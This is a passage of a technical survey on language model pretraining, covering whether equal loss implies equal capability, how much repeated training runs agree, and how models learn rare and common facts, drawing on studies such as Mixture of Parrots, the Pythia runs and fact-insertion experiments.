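In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained models of both kinds on the same data, about 63 billion tokens per model, and compared models with the same perplexity, and therefore the same loss, on held-out text. The mixture-of-experts models consistently did better on questions about world knowledge, such as TriviaQA, while the two kinds did about equally well on commonsense and mathematics. Because the training data were the same and the models had no further training before the tests, none of the differences discussed so far can explain the result.

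There is a counting argument that the total number of weights should matter for storing facts. Suppose a model has to store n yes-or-no facts that follow no pattern, so that there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. A model with W weights of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it can handle every possible set only if cW is at least n. Extra experts add weights, and therefore room for facts, with little extra computation. Jelassi and colleagues checked this by training models to memorise invented phone books. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

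Extra experts helped much less with reasoning. In finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, performance depended mainly on the number of active parameters. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a single-layer model needs a certain layer width to solve some problems of this kind, however many experts it has.

Minor facts barely affect the loss, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so one model can have memorised many more of them than another with the same loss. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a given loss either by memorising more or by reasoning better, and that the architecture favours one or the other. But their training data included Wikipedia and the training questions from the benchmarks they tested on, which probably rewarded memorisation more than ordinary web text would.

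These results seem at odds with the TriviaQA curve that Du and colleagues found. Their 32-billion-parameter model had about 21 times as much room for facts as their 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet it did no better on trivia at the same loss. A possible explanation is that a small model needs many more tokens to reach a given loss, so it sees each fact more often, which could make up for its lack of room. Jelassi and colleagues trained all their models on about the same number of tokens, so repetition could not compensate. If that is right, a model's score on factual questions depends on its size and on how often it has seen each fact, and models of different sizes fall on the same curve when these two effects happen to balance. None of these studies tested this directly.

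Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) also found unequal capability at equal loss, this time in reasoning. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, they trained families of mixture-of-experts models with different numbers of total and active parameters. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token were more accurate at reasoning. Memorisation improved with total parameters, as in the phone-book experiment, while reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio of training tokens to parameters.

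The two studies agree that total size helps with facts, but they disagree about reasoning. The dense models tested by Jelassi and colleagues used more active parameters to reach a given perplexity, so the later result, from Nakamura and colleagues, suggests they should reason better, but they showed no advantage. The studies may disagree partly because they matched models differently. Jelassi and colleagues matched them on held-out text, while Nakamura and colleagues matched them on training loss, which a model can also lower by memorising its training text. If some models did so, models with equal training loss could differ in held-out loss.

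*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares models with equal resources instead of equal loss, so it is only indirect evidence on this question. With about 20% of their weights active, 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones on every type of benchmark. Before any fine-tuning, those with a larger share active were better than dense models at knowledge but worse at reasoning. Whether a mixture-of-experts model shows this pattern therefore depends on how the designer sets up the experts.

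The correspondence between perplexity and capability therefore depends on the kind of architectural change. Replacing one dense design with another hardly affects capability at a given loss, on average, but changing the ratio of total to active parameters can alter what a model is good at, even with the same data and the same loss.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning

Most of these scores come from pretrained models tested directly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can produce differences that direct tests miss.

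*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed in an artificial setting that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. The models predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. The text came from three sources with known probabilities: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states that each produce tokens, and an existing language model. Liu and colleagues could therefore calculate the lowest possible loss exactly and train models until they nearly reached it. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones did better on these probes, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three datasets.

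They also compared models of the same size. One had ordinary training, and the other had an additional training goal designed to hurt its probe scores without changing its loss. A third entry was a lookup table, which gave the probe the exact probabilities instead of a network's activations:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
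| Training that works against the probe | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst probe scores. Both tasks require learning to name the parts of a sentence's hidden structure, and the table's perfect predictions are a poor starting point for that.

This is consistent with the mathematics of equal loss. The two trained networks' losses are only 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the entropy, so the networks must make similar predictions when used directly. By the earlier bound, the average total variation distance between their predictions is at most about 0.13. The probe scores differ because the networks organise information differently internally, which loss does not measure.

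Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the noise in ordinary training keeps moving a network towards flatter solutions even after its loss has stopped falling. In their experiments, flatter networks had better probe scores. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one, so training has more solutions available and can reach a flatter one.

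No model of real text is known to be this close to the entropy, so the experiment by itself says little about ordinary language models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, provide a more realistic case. They varied weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, while pretraining models of up to 4 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions. Three of their models, all from the OLMo-2-1B design and trained on 210 billion tokens, compare as follows:

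| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Direct accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | highest of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | between the other two |

The first two models have practically the same loss. The gap of 0.012 nats is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds in the 300-million-parameter models discussed earlier. The third model is clearly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity about 10% higher than the first. But like the second, it did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning.

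The direct scores, averaged over five tests of language understanding and commonsense, are lower when the loss is higher. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not seem to affect scores before fine-tuning. That fits their other models, whose scores changed by a point at most, but not the five-point drop in this group. The single-curve studies would predict such a drop for a model with a higher loss. The models' order changed only with further training, and Han and colleagues report that higher weight decay also helped when they fine-tuned models on the same five tests. So the study is evidence against using loss to predict how well a model will adapt, but it gives no reason to doubt that loss predicts direct scores.

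This group contained only four models, and Han and colleagues took the one with a weight decay of 0.1 from an earlier study, so some unnoticed difference in its training could have contributed to the result. The wider pattern has stronger support. They pretrained another group of models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them 216 times under various settings, and higher weight decay in pretraining kept giving better results. Simple probes could also read the activations of models with higher weight decay more accurately, much as in the artificial experiments, though Han and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

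Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made no difference to their curves, but they tested only two values, 0.033 and 0.1, and did not fine-tune their models, so the two results are compatible. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model has reason to look beyond its pretraining loss, especially when choosing between models with nearly equal losses. It is unclear how much this matters for today's largest assistants, because Han and colleagues fine-tuned small models for three passes over each dataset, and they caution that larger models and other kinds of post-training may behave differently.

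## How closely runs agree on the next token

Two models with equal loss and equal test scores can still give different probabilities at every point in a text. Fehlauer and colleagues measured these differences by giving the models from the Pythia runs the same text and comparing their predictions. They repeated the comparison throughout training to see when the predictions became more similar and when they diverged.

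They took five of the ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested these on a sample of 4,662 tokens held out from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. At each position they computed the KL divergence from one run's next-token probabilities to another's, then averaged over pairs of runs and over positions. They repeated this at checkpoints from the untrained network up to step 128,000, where a step is one update of the weights.

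Other researchers have measured agreement by correlating two models' surprisals, which can mislead. Untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, and the remaining differences are noise, so their surprisals are uncorrelated even though their predictions barely differ and the KL divergence between them is small. If two models ranked every token in the same order but one was far more confident, their surprisals would correlate almost perfectly, though the KL divergence could be large.

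### Four phases of training

Until about step 16, every run still gives all tokens in the vocabulary nearly equal probability. The outputs may change so little because Pythia's training starts with very small adjustments to the weights and increases them gradually.

Between steps 16 and 256, the runs rapidly become more alike. They are learning to predict each token by how common it is, mostly ignoring context, so "the" gets a high probability after almost any phrase. All the runs train on the same data, so they learn the same frequencies.

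From step 256 to about step 2,000 the runs move sharply apart, even though their loss keeps falling. They are starting to use context, and there are a great many patterns to pick up. One run might learn early that "York" often follows "New", while another is quicker to learn when to close a bracket. (These examples are only illustrations, since Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far the predictions differed and not which patterns each run had learned.)

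After step 2,000, the runs' predictions slowly become more similar again. At the same time, the models start to benefit more from a long context, measured by how much easier the 500th token is to predict from the previous 400 tokens than from the previous 50. Earlier work links this change to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Aldous Finch", an induction head can supply "Finch" the next time "Aldous" appears. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training. This is plausible because the text determines what to copy, so all runs with induction heads should make much the same prediction. However, the only evidence is that the two changes happen at the same time.

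Larger models reconverge faster. The smallest ones mostly level off at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way to the last checkpoint, and finish about as far apart as they were at the start of training. They had plenty of time left to converge, so this counts against Betker's claim, unless 14 million parameters are too few for it to apply. Untrained models agree because none of them has learned anything, so care is needed in comparing them with trained models, which agree about a great deal and differ over the rest.

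The results for the 410-million-parameter models may understate how well normal runs agree. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs at that size had gone wrong. If the five runs here include either one, the average divergence will be too high.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same pattern on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, when they compared how the runs divided their probability between the two. They also checked MultiBERT, a set of repeated runs of a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. No checkpoints were available between the start and step 20,000, so they could not examine the early phases, but the runs again moved apart and then slowly closer.

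### Where the runs disagree

Until step 256, the divergence is about the same at every position because the models hardly use context. After that it varies widely. The token "ptions", the end of a word such as "options", had a divergence of about 0.01. Ordinary words such as "known" and "visual" ranked in the middle at 0.41, and "LEY", a fragment in capitals, ranked highest at 2.87. Several of the tokens with the lowest divergence were word endings, which are largely determined by the start of the word.

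Runs stay fairly close on common tokens throughout the phase of sharp divergence, but on rare tokens they move far apart and finish further apart than they were before training. Runs also agree better on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). Function words are also common, so the two patterns could be the same effect, but a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size together supported the main results.

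The runs' predictions varied particularly on nouns. In the 410-million-parameter models, predictions for nouns were no closer at the end of training than at the start, and were sometimes further apart. This held about equally for singular nouns, plural nouns and proper names. The runs agreed more on verbs, especially simple forms such as the past tense.

Runs also agreed strongly on tokens that the finished models predicted very easily. Agreement depended little on how hard a token was to predict once its surprisal was above about 0.7 nats.

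The answer to a factual question is usually a name, a date or another content word, often a rare one. If runs disagree most about such words, factual knowledge is a natural place to look for differences between them. But the study did not measure factual knowledge, and a sample of 4,662 tokens would probably contain none of the minor facts in the earlier example. Much of the disagreement could also be harmless. After "she picked up the", one run might predict "phone" and another "book", and neither would be wrong. The results were similar for proper names and ordinary nouns, but this doesn't show whether missing facts contribute to the disagreement. Free word choice alone could produce this much variation in every kind of noun, and missing facts could add to it without a noticeable effect.

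 Free word choice alone could make nouns of every kind this variable, and missing facts could add to the effect without standing out.

### How much the loss itself varies

While predictions for individual tokens can differ a lot, the average loss hardly changes from run to run. The table adds a hobbyist's experiment to the figures for the 300-million-parameter models discussed earlier. For a blog post, Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a model of 163 million parameters several times on 3.26 billion tokens. The figures are standard deviations of the loss, in nats:

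| Experiment | Runs per condition | Everything varied | Starting weights only | Other randomness only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 5 | 0.0082 | 0.0076 | 0.0072 (data order) |
| Thomas | 3 | 0.0155 | 0.0121 | 0.0087 (mainly dropout) |

Dropout is a technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal signals, here 10%, at each step of training.

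In the top row, varying both the starting weights and the data order gave a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 nats, which is less than expected if their effects were independent. Their variances would then add, giving a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105 nats.

One possible reason is chance. With only five runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.0082 is compatible with a true value from about 0.005 to 0.024. The other possible reason is that training amplifies small differences, as in the butterfly experiments of Kwok and colleagues. Changing either source of randomness would then be enough to make a run diverge, and changing both would add little further variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier work in support of this explanation.

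The three figures determine the size of the overlap. Let a be the variance due to the starting weights alone, b the variance due to the data order alone, and x the variance that depends on their combination. Varying only the starting weights gives a variance of a + x on average, varying only the order gives b + x, and varying both gives a + b + x. Solving for x gives about 63% of the total variance, although an estimate from so few runs is very rough.

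In Thomas's experiment, the variances from the separate sources do nearly add up to the total, since √(0.0121² + 0.0087²) is 0.0149. With three runs per condition, some shared between conditions, this could easily be a coincidence. Thomas calculated the variance by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than that, the usual correction for small samples, would raise the three standard deviations to about 0.019, 0.015 and 0.011.

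Thomas repeated one run with the same seed on a different machine, more than a month later, and got the same weights, down to the last bit. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee this, but here the match means that the variation came from the seeds, not the hardware. The best and worst of the three fully reseeded runs differed by 0.038 nats, which is more than Thomas had gained from several changes to the training method. A developer who compares two methods with one run each may therefore mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between methods.

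### What averaging several runs reveals

The loss varies little between runs because it averages over millions of tokens, and each run's better predictions on some tokens offset its worse predictions on others. Averaging the predictions of several runs reveals these differences. In the split of the excess loss, the variation between the 300-million-parameter runs was about 0.23 nats, nearly 30 times the standard deviation of their losses. When runs make fairly similar predictions, the average KL divergence between two of them is about twice the variation, which here would be about 0.46 nats per token.

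Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave ensembles most of the gain they got from varying both, with data order helping somewhat more. Either source of variation alone therefore produces most of the differences between runs that matter for prediction.

The gain from ensembling extends to whole answers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested its models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. One 300-million-parameter model averaged 58.5% accuracy, and an ensemble of five averaged 63.0%.

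The study's explanation comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who showed that a network may learn only one of several clues when any one of them is enough for a correct prediction. For instance, a model could predict "Paris" from the word "French" or from a mention of the Seine. Independent runs learn different clues by chance, and an ensemble can use them all. Consistent with this, ten models trained jointly as parts of one large network beat a single model by only 0.02 nats.

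Limited model capacity doesn't explain why single runs miss so much. The researchers generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model and 3.32 for the ensemble. However, a model trained similarly on text from only one model reached 3.43, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on combining several runs.

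### Model size and width

These ensembles complicate the finding that larger models agree more. Averaging four models raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 4.0 at 300 million, 3.4 at 600 million and 5.5 at 1.4 billion. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the gains show no sign that the larger models differed less. All of these models were trained on the same 200 million tokens, repeated several times, whereas the Pythia models had about 300 billion. Runs of a larger model may agree more only if the model also gets more data.

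Theory gives some reason to expect agreement between wide networks, which have many units in each layer. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) studied networks trained on fresh data and found that, early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test items. This agreement lasted throughout training on a simple image task, but in language modelling the networks became less alike later in training.

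The paper found two causes. Part of each network's output depends on its starting weights, and doubling the width halves the variance of this part. Averaging several networks removes this variance. Narrow networks also share an error that averaging can't remove, and ensembles of them did worse than one wide network.

In some theoretical models, ensembling only has the effect of making a single model wider. In random-feature models, for example, only the last layer learns and the rest of the network stays random. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows that as an ensemble of such models grows, its predictions approach those of a single, infinitely wide one. The language-model results differ, since ensembles of 300-million-parameter models had a lower projected loss than a single model of unlimited size. But ensembles of 150-million-parameter models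 had a higher projected loss than that single model, which fits the idea that smaller networks share an error. Repeating a small dataset may also make runs differ from one another more than they do in the theory.

### Repeated runs above a billion parameters

*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants of it with different starting weights, data orders or subsets of the data. The variants had different output distributions but became more similar during training. This supports the direction of the Pythia result at a larger size, but the abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how close the runs came.

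Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, approached the question from the generated text. They had several models continue the openings of a million web pages, then trained classifiers to identify which model had written each continuation. One classifier used only word counts (strictly, token counts), and the other was a transformer that could also use word order and context:

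| Models to tell apart | Chance | Word counts | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six published families, 7 billion parameters each | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Three sizes, same training data | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Three seeds, 1 billion parameters | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Three sets of starting weights, same data order | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The models that differed only in seed were much harder to tell apart than models from different developers, but the classifiers still did better than chance. They did nearly as well with word counts alone as with the full text, so they were mostly detecting slight preferences for certain words. Data order affected these preferences more than the starting weights did.

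The seed experiments in the table used 100 billion training tokens. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, the runs became steadily harder to tell apart, whether they differed in data order or in starting weights. This is the best evidence here that runs above a billion parameters keep converging late in training.

An accuracy of 46% does not mean the runs' predictions were nearly identical. Suppose two models differ by an average KL divergence of only 0.05 nats per token. Over 512 tokens this adds up to about 26 nats, so anyone who could look up both models' probabilities could almost always tell which one wrote the text. The classifiers had only the text, and they would also struggle to notice that one model gives a different birthplace for a minor historical figure. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the differences are unlikely to matter much in practice,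 but their test is a poor way to detect differences in specific facts.

### Traces of the starting weights

Some differences between runs may exist before training begins. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed strings of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which next token each model gave the highest probability. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, we would expect each token to rank first about 0.002% of the time. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for 6.35% of the longest strings. With another seed, a different token ranked first for 10.20% of them. The effect was far weaker in a small model with the Llama design, where no token exceeded 0.09%.

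This is compatible with the nearly uniform outputs at the start of Pythia's training. A token can be the most probable in many contexts even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

Li and colleagues trace the preference to the architecture. Common activation functions, which transform the signals inside each layer, treat positive and negative values differently, which pushes the internal representations of all texts towards one direction. Attention, which combines information from different positions in a text, strengthens the effect. The random starting weights determine the direction, and the tokens that best match it rank highest.

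Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SeedPrints* that the preference persists through training strongly enough to tell apart models that differ only in their starting weights. They present this as a way to establish where a model came from, and found that the method still worked after prolonged training, a change of subject matter and modifications to the weights. But a test built to detect this trace can succeed even if the trace doesn't affect any answer that a user would notice.

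Other effects of the starting weights can disappear, depending on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent and small weight adjustments, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, even though every network fit its training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes over the data barely changed this gap. With Adam, which adapts the adjustment for each weight and whose variants are standard for language models, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of plain gradient descent removed the gap.

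Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and measured total accuracy, so their result doesn't show that two networks with different seeds end up making the same predictions. Even if training erased the effect of scale on accuracy, the networks could still make different mistakes.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the traces either. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three of their 1-billion-parameter models, which had different pretrained weights, on the same instructions in the same order. The transformer classifier still identified the source of a text 40.8% of the time. When they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model and changed only the order of the instructions, its accuracy was 40.3%, so brief fine-tuning made identical models distinguishable.

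## Why every run learns common facts and only some learn rare ones

Models trained with the same recipe differ most in their predictions of rare content words. Whether they also learn different facts depends on how a model learns a fact. Its recall of the fact improves a little each time the training text mentions it, then loses part of that gain before the next mention.

### One fact, mention by mention

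It is hard to count how often an ordinary fact appears in trillions of tokens, so researchers insert invented facts into the training data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Hoyeon Chang, Jinho Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write passages about imaginary things, such as a government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints, mixing the passages into the ordinary training data. In one condition, each passage appeared once. In the other two, it appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, repeated word for word in one and newly paraphrased each time in the other. After every step, they measured the log-probability the model gave the right answer in 1,800 test items.

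The log-probability rose sharply within a few steps of each mention and then fell only part of the way back, so repeated mentions added up. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The remaining share of the gain fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last mention, so a model lost about as much between 10 and 100 steps as between 100 and 1,000.

The larger model gained more from each mention, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per mention than one trained on 170 billion. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues suggest that more training data helps mainly because it contains more facts and repeats them more often. When batches (the text used for each update of the weights) were a sixteenth of the normal size, each mention had more effect, but the model would have lost the whole gain after far fewer tokens.

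From this they propose a "learnability threshold". If the gap between mentions is so long that the model forgets everything it gained, it never learns the fact, however long training continues. As a made-up example of how this could work, suppose a model starts by giving the right birthplace a probability of 0.001, each mention adds 2 nats to the log-probability, and a fixed share of the total gain survives until the next mention. (Real forgetting slows down over time, so the fixed share is a simplification.) To give the birthplace a probability of one half, the model needs a total gain of 6.2 nats. If 80% survives each gap, the gain reaches 6.7 nats at the fifth mention. If the mentions are further apart and only half survives, the gain approaches 4 nats and the probability never exceeds about 5%.

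In the second case, the model never forgets everything but still doesn't learn the fact. The real threshold could therefore be a shorter gap than the one that causes complete forgetting. The threshold remains a hypothesis, because Hoyeon Chang and colleagues extrapolated it from forgetting curves and did not observe a model failing to learn a fact over a whole training run. They also expect the threshold to differ between facts, for instance because related facts elsewhere in the data can help or interfere.

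### Which mentions count

Later experiments have inserted invented facts throughout pretraining. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,048 such facts, including one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and trained models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, in varied documents. Models trained in one language had near-chance multiple-choice accuracy on facts they had never seen. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, so going from 20 mentions to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 500.

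This gradual rise is an average over many facts, so it does not rule out a sharp threshold for each fact. If those thresholds were spread widely enough, the average would still rise gradually.

Gaber and colleagues mainly studied whether a mention in one language helps a model answer in another, and found that it hardly does. In their smaller English–Arabic model, a mention in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, and at 7 billion parameters it helped only 5.9% as much. Almost nothing transferred even between two copies of English when each had its own set of tokens. So a fact that is common worldwide can still be rare in the form a particular question requires.

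Varied wording also affects how well models learn facts. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues found that models tended to forget more slowly when they saw paraphrases instead of exact repeats. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models learned invented facts better from varied documents than from bare structured lists of the same facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an extreme case in fine-tuning. The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another, then asked about the first nineteen. Accuracy was 2.9% if the model had trained on repeated statements and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples. Varied examples gave higher accuracy with all three random seeds.

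More mentions of a fact may not always improve recall. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) inserted facts between 10 and 10,000 times into 58 billion tokens of training text. Beyond some number of insertions, models recalled less, and they eventually did worse than models that had never seen the inserted facts. Larger models peaked at fewer insertions. These results are hard to reconcile with the steady rise that Gaber and colleagues report, and it isn't clear which difference between the experiments is responsible. If too much repetition also reduces recall in ordinary text, models could recall some very common facts less reliably than the rest of this account assumes.

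### Frequency and storage capacity

The same dependence on frequency appears with real facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall facts about frequently mentioned subjects better, and that rarely mentioned ones remain difficult even for large models. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence naming certain people, places and things. They then asked about those subjects in Persian, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in English. It recalled only a small fraction of the facts. On facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in the English text, it scored close to chance, although it did moderately well on those with frequently mentioned subjects.

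A weaker edit, which removed only the sentences containing both the subject and the answer, did not erase the evidence for a fact, so other sentences must have carried hints. Counting only the sentences that state a fact outright therefore underestimates how much evidence for it a model has seen.

The effect of a fact's frequency depends on how much the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on invented biographies and found that they stored a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. Real training data is mostly ordinary text, which also takes up capacity, so Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a model counted as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie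 Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

They found that accuracy jumped rather than rising gradually. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, 70-million-parameter models had learned almost nothing when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Models of 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, went from near zero at 30% to about 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share of biographies was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as model size increased, then quickly rose above 60%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar jump when they varied the share in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

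Extra training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model trained for sixteen times as long saw each one about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. Models of the same size passed 60% when the share of biographies was higher, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity reaches the lowest loss by using each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up, so it is worthwhile only if the fact comes up often enough to reduce the loss more than using the same capacity to predict web text in general. Larger models have already learned the most useful general patterns, so they gain less from using extra capacity on web text, and rarer facts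 become worth storing. Suppose the excess loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α) as capacity M grows. One more unit of capacity then reduces it by an amount proportional to M^(−α−1), and the minimum frequency for a fact worth storing falls at the same rate. With α at 0.3, doubling the capacity would lower that minimum by a factor of about 2.5. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the minimum frequency follows a power law in model size, both for the biographies and for knowledge taken from Wikipedia.

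A model may therefore learn more facts from less material. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset of the biographies, each remaining one appeared more often, and the models memorised significantly more biographies in total. The forgetting account also predicts this, because the gaps between mentions get shorter, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

The knapsack argument doesn't determine which of several equally common facts a run will store. In the earlier example of 20,000 such facts, storing any half gives the same loss, so two runs can both minimise the loss and still store different halves.

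### Learning times and the smooth loss curve

If models learn facts and patterns at distinct moments, it may seem odd that the loss curve is so smooth. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at what happens underneath it. They trained more than 110 models and tracked the loss on individual held-out tokens, each in its own context. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops over a fairly short stretch of training, and settles on a lower plateau. They fitted each one with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

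loss at step t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here λ sets how sudden the drop is, and τ is the learning time, the training step at which half the drop has happened. Suppose the loss on each of three tokens drops suddenly by 3 nats, one at step 1,000, one at step 10,000 and one at step 100,000. Their average loss then falls by 1 nat at each of those steps. With a million tokens and a million different learning times, the individual drops blend into a smooth curve.

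The shape of that curve depends on how the learning times are distributed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, with a tail that roughly followed a power law. The drops in loss had much the same shape whenever they happened, so Wang and colleagues could replace every token's drop with one average shape, place a copy at each learning time, and recover the rate at which the total loss fell.

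This also worked when Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data across 50 runs, and model size across 60 runs, up to about 6 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on only 10 billion tokens each. The sigmoid is a convenient summary of noisy curves, and they don't claim that every token follows it exactly.

The models were late to learn rare tokens, tokens that need a long context, and tokens from specialised text. They learned tokens from knowledge-oriented text later than those from books, papers and general web pages, and they learned code last. The loss on some tokens never dropped during training.

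Wang and colleagues plotted the loss of several tokens in three independent runs with different seeds, and each token's loss dropped at nearly the same point in all three. They conclude that when a token is learned depends mainly on the token and not on chance. The plots are weak support for this, because they show only chosen examples and the paper gives no statistic for the other tokens.

Tyler Chang, Zhuowen Tu and Benjamin Bergen ran a stronger test in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times on the same 5.1 billion tokens, with different starting weights and data orders, and tracked the loss on each of a million held-out tokens across 222 checkpoints. They defined a token's learning time as the point, on a logarithmic scale of steps, where its smoothed loss curve first gets halfway from chance to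 its lowest value. These learning times had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in a second run than to 99.93% of the second run's other curves.

Some tokens became harder to predict at the same stage in every run. The data came in a different order each time, so a long gap since a particular mention can't explain this kind of forgetting. Tyler Chang and colleagues attribute it to changes that every model goes through as it learns, such as moving on from predictions based on the last few words.

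Still, much of the 0.84 arises because all runs learn common tokens before rare ones. In regressions, a token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in its learning time, averaged over the five runs. A rough calculation, which assumes that frequency has the same effect in every run, puts the correlation for tokens of equal frequency at about 0.5. So the general order of learning is similar across runs, but the order in which they learn two equally rare tokens is considerably less consistent. The learning curves of rarer tokens also varied more between runs.

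In a third comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two models on different mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic problems, then compared the order in which the models learned roughly 6,000 test problems. The correlation was 0.87, with weaker agreement among the problems learned late. Because the runs differed in their data mixture, this comparison doesn't directly test the effect of changing the seed. The length of a problem also probably affects when it is learned, much as frequency does for ordinary tokens.

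None of the three tests measures agreement on specific facts separately. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar, topic or word choice, so the correlation over all tokens could be high even if agreement about birthplaces were much lower.

### The uncertain band

Together, these results suggest that every run learns the facts far above the threshold, because they come up so often that luck hardly matters, and that no run learns the facts far below it. Runs differ in which facts they learn near the threshold. This is an inference from the experiments on forgetting, capacity and learning times, none of which tested it by checking which facts each run knew.

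The table shows what the account would mean for two recipes, one with a higher loss and one with a lower loss. All the numbers are invented. Each row has facts a third as common as the row above, and three times as many of them. The last two columns give the share of runs that learn any given fact in the row:

| Mentions in training text | Number of facts | Higher loss | Lower loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
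| 2,700 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 900 | 300 | 90% | 100% |
| 300 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 2,700 | 10% | 50% |
| 33 | 8,100 | 0% | 10% |
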